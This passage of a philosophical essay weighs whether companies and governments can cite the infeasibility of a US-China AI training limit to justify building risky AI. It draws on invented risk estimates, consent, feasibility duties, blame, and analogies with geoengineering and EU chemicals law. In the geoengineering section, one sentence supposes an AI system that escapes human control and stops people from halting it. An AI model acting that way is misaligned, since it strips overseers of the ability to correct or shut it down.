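In the last section's invented estimates, a single company had a 0.06 chance of bringing about the limit and the US government had 0.24. If the company makes the sacrifices the attempt requires, the overall risk rises slightly, from 10 to 10.17 per cent. If the government does, the risk falls to 9.18 per cent. Poor odds of a treaty could therefore justify a company's decision not to stake everything on one without justifying the government's decision not to try.

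The company may still have less risky steps available, such as publishing a detailed offer to stop certain training runs if its rivals do. Suppose the risk is only 10.05 per cent if such a step fails. The step then needs just a 1 per cent chance of success to be worth taking. It would probably be less likely to succeed than a riskier campaign, but a 2 per cent chance would be enough.

Changing the other inputs changes the answer a good deal:

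| What changes in the costly attempt | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| The delay is more dangerous, so the limit leaves a risk of 8% | 20% |
| Failure gives a careless rival a long lead, and leaves a risk of 12% | 29% |
| A failed attempt still improves inspections, and leaves a risk of 9.9% | None |

The government's 24 per cent is enough to justify trying unless failure would give a careless rival a long lead. Someone who defends building and thinks Washington shouldn't try would therefore do better to explain how a failed attempt would do that much damage than to repeat that Beijing probably won't agree. An attempt seems unlikely to do that much damage if neither side has to stop until both have ratified the proposal, but it might if the United States stops first in the hope that China will follow.

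People can use this test without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If all three risks were a tenth as large, the attempt would still need a 9 per cent chance of success to pass. But the government's attempt would then reduce the risk by only 0.08 percentage points, and ordinary drawbacks, such as slower medical progress, could more easily outweigh the gain.

A modest proposal sometimes does better than an ambitious one. Suppose that a narrower agreement, covering only the most dangerous kinds of training, would leave a risk of 8 per cent but had a 60 per cent chance of success. If failure did the same harm as before, seeking this agreement would bring the overall risk down to 9 per cent, slightly lower than seeking the full limit would. The union makes the same kind of choice when it settles for a 10 per cent raise. Carey points out that caution is also risky, because settling for less can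 close off something better. The narrower agreement would be better than this calculation implies if it trained inspectors who could later enforce the full limit, and worse if it persuaded voters that the problem was over.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

The calculation treats a percentage point of risk as equally bad whoever creates it, and whether or not the people exposed to it consented. That seems wrong. Suppose a patient has a 12 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. The operation is the safer choice, but the surgeon still can't perform it if the patient refuses. Nobody has asked most of the world's population whether they accept the risks of advanced AI.

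Defenders of building risky AI can reply that nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and that we let drivers and airlines put strangers at risk without asking them. But those risks are tiny, regulated by law, and borne mostly by people who also drive and fly, and none of this is true of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

They can also reply that a limit harms people who didn't consent to it, such as patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found sooner. This is a better point, and it is a reason to make a limit no longer or broader than necessary. But delaying a cure differs from exposing a healthy person to a new danger. Even someone who rejects that distinction has to count the risk to healthy people as well as the harm to patients.

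The objection about consent doesn't help Washington choose between its options, because people face a risk they haven't agreed to whether or not it negotiates. The objection matters more for a company. Suppose the company correctly calculates that campaigning for a limit would leave a risk of 10.17 per cent and building would leave 10. The campaign is then not the safer option, but the company still hasn't shown that it is entitled to help create the 10 per cent risk. An elected government can claim some authority to accept risks for its own citizens. A company has no such authority, and neither government has it over the citizens of other countries.

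### Duties to make a limit feasible

Gilabert separates the question of whether someone should bring about an outcome, supposing they can, from the question of whether they should do so given the obstacles they face now. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second may have a *dynamic duty*, a duty to expand our ability to do what justice requires. Gilabert presents this as an alternative both to lowering our principles until they are easy to satisfy and to ignoring whether anyone can satisfy them.

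An infeasible outcome is worth keeping in the ranking because the ranking helps us choose the best of what is left, act quickly if circumstances change, and remember to look for steps that would change them. Suppose an official believes that a verified limit would be best, an incident channel second best and no cooperation worst. If the limit is infeasible this year, she should support the channel and prefer a design that inspectors could later use.

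Gilabert distinguishes whether people can reach an arrangement from whether it would last. A dynamic duty may have to address both. Negotiators might get two signatures while Trump and Xi are on friendly terms, but the limit would also have to last under their successors. Training inspectors and winning support in both American parties would help with that.

The invented risks show how preparation can be worthwhile. Suppose that Washington's chance of success today is only 8 per cent. An attempt that increases the risk if it fails would then leave an overall risk of 10.06 per cent, slightly worse than building. If a year of preparation raised the chance of success to 24 per cent, while AI progress raised the risk left by a successful limit from 5 per cent to 7, the overall risk would be 9.66 per cent and the attempt would be worth making. But if Washington prepared for so long that a successful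 limit left a risk of 9.5 per cent, the attempt would again be worse than building. So a dynamic duty has a deadline, and a government that keeps preparing without setting a date for making an offer may be failing in that duty.

*The Concept of Feasibility* observes that we might be required to try for an infeasible outcome, but only if getting closer to it is itself desirable and feasible. With AI, getting closer isn't always desirable. A limit that bound only the most careful developers might be worse than none, although better inspection equipment is useful even if nobody signs a treaty. Tremblay D'Ettorre, in *Doing Our Best*, more radically questions whether we should accept a feasibility constraint on duties of justice at all. Climate justice is her test case, since it may require people to work towards ends that turn out to be infeasible.

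A developer that says "a limit would be good, but it's infeasible this year" should therefore be able to say what it is doing to make a limit more feasible next year.

### When blame outlasts the chance to act

Southwood thinks we feel torn about infeasible demands because we use "ought" both in deliberation, to settle what to do, and in criticism, to hold people to account. In his view, feasibility limits only the first use. Suppose that Australia can't close its offshore centres for asylum seekers within a week. Telling the cabinet that it ought to close them by then would be useless. But if we conclude that justice doesn't demand closing them that soon, we seem to let Australia off too easily, especially if its own past decisions are the reason it can't.

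Southwood argues that we often criticise people for failing to do things that were infeasible at the time, even when they did not create the obstacle. They may have neglected to make the action feasible, or the obstacle may have been a fault in their character.

Carey isn't convinced that these cases separate blame from feasibility. The man who burned the book, like Adams when he went to the cinema, had an earlier chance to do the right thing. We blame people for bad character because we assume they could have improved it. Carey suggests that if it was never feasible for someone to act well, we probably wouldn't blame them.

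For AI, the two views nearly always agree. Suppose that by 2030 dangerous models are running on thousands of untracked computers. Officials could then truthfully say that limits on training can no longer contain them. On either view, we could still criticise the governments that could have acted in 2026 and didn't, because present infeasibility is a complete defence only for those who could never have made a limit feasible.

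A president who took office in 2029, after the opportunity had passed, would be a harder case. On Carey's view, she might be personally blameless. But the United States is a group agent that continues from one president to the next, so it could still owe other countries an apology or compensation for what it did before her presidency, and she would have to arrange it.

Compensation can't address every catastrophic risk. A developer with enough money or insurance could pay the victims of a cyberattack or a limited biological attack, but it couldn't pay anyone after human extinction. For the worst outcomes, it can help only the people now at risk, and only beforehand, by reducing the danger and giving them some say in whether to accept it.

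### Solar geoengineering and the lesser evil

Philosophers have had a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could work quickly, but it wouldn't remove carbon dioxide and might disrupt rainfall. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued for research into it because efforts to cut emissions had gone so badly. He still thought cutting emissions was the better solution.

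Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, criticises the following argument. We ought to cut emissions, but we aren't. If this continues, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so we should start researching it now to have it ready.

Even if geoengineering would be the right choice in such an emergency, Gardiner's main objections still apply. The present generation would be helping to cause the emergency by not making emissions cuts that it could make, so it would owe its descendants much more than a research programme. It might owe them money, help for displaced people, and the cuts themselves. Gardiner also doubts that people who have been too selfish to reduce emissions would use geoengineering fairly. And someone who forces others to choose between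 two evils has done wrong even if the others choose the lesser one.

In terms of the four effects, the argument for geoengineering is mistaken if it treats emissions cuts as excluded. The obstacles to cuts are mostly soft, and they include the unwillingness of some governments that make the argument. So further cuts should still be compared with geoengineering, governments have a duty to make them easier, and those that refuse are still to blame.

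The replies to Gardiner come mostly from nonideal theory. David Morrow and Toby Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, grant that an ideally just world wouldn't use geoengineering. But many countries aren't doing their share, and the people who suffer as a result may need protection that doesn't depend on everyone else behaving well. This reply is most convincing when it comes from a poor, low-lying country that has emitted very little. Such a country isn't one of those failing to do their share, so it passes Cohen's interpersonal test, which a large emitter would struggle to pass. Even so, Morrow and Svoboda conclude that their approach supports reflecting sunlight only weakly, and that it supports removing carbon dioxide from the air more strongly if the cost falls far enough.

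Their reply partly applies to AI. If the United States and China won't stop, a small country may be right to develop AI defences that nobody would need in a better world. The leading developers are more like a large emitter proposing solar geoengineering than like the low-lying country. They would find it much harder to use the same reply, because their own work is a large part of the danger.

The parallel is imperfect in other ways. Governments can cut emissions and research geoengineering at the same time, but nobody can keep to a limit on AI training while exceeding it. Supporters of building are therefore closer to having to choose one or the other, although they could still prepare for a limit while building. On the other hand, people could stop spraying particles, whereas an AI system that had escaped human control might prevent anyone from stopping it. Particles already in the upper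 atmosphere would fall out within a few years, although stopping suddenly after decades of use would cause rapid warming, a serious danger.

### Who has to prove it

Much of the disagreement over infeasibility is about what we should assume when the evidence is poor. The chance that Beijing would accept a limit could be 10 per cent or 50. Whichever side has to prove its case will lose, whether that is supporters arguing that a limit is feasible or developers arguing that it isn't.

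In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content. Under the precautionary principle, when an activity may cause serious harm and waiting may make the harm irreversible, governments shouldn't postpone preventive measures just because the science is uncertain.

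If Druzin and colleagues are right, a developer can't demand proof that a catastrophe is coming before accepting any restrictions. But the principle deals with uncertainty about the harm, and the argument for risky AI also depends on whether a safer alternative exists. A developer could admit the danger and still say that it has no choice.

The EU chemicals regulation, REACH, has a rule for that situation. Companies need permission to use certain hazardous substances. A company that can't show it adequately controls the risk may still get permission, but only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies. When judging whether an alternative is suitable, the authorities consider whether it would reduce the overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

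The EU's courts examined this rule in *Sweden v Commission*. In 2016 the European Commission had allowed a company to keep supplying two lead-based pigments, used to colour paint and plastics. Sweden objected that safer alternatives existed. In 2019 the General Court annulled the permission. It held that the applicant must prove there is no suitable alternative, and that the Commission must check the evidence properly. If more than negligible doubt remains, the Commission can't grant permission. The Commission had tried to deal with its doubts by allowing the pigments only where alternatives didn't perform well enough. The court took this as a sign that the Commission hadn't finished its assessment. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

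A similar rule for AI would require a developer to compare its planned system with narrower ones and explain, with evidence, why they wouldn't do the job. Asserting that safer options had failed wouldn't be enough. Licensing the system "only where nothing safer would work" wouldn't solve the problem if the developer decided when that was the case. There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, which knows most about its own system, profits from building it, and exposes other people to a danger they haven't accepted.

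As in the highway case, the comparison is weaker when the safer course needs a rival power's cooperation. If the regulator asks what is feasible for the applicant, an AI company could honestly answer that it can't bring about the US-China limit. The regulator would then have to ask its own government, which can make the rival an offer that the company can't. Refusing permission also has different effects in the two cases, since customers of a paint maker that can't use lead may buy a safer paint, while a model that one country refuses to license may be built by another. The regulator would have to consider whether its refusal would make the world safer or more dangerous.

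Supporters of a limit also have a burden of proof, because a limit would restrict what other people may do and might delay real benefits. They should have to show that it would reduce the overall risk and that somebody could take a worthwhile first step towards it, but not that China will sign, since nobody can know that before the United States makes an offer. If the US government says it can't make one, it is better placed than anybody else to explain why.
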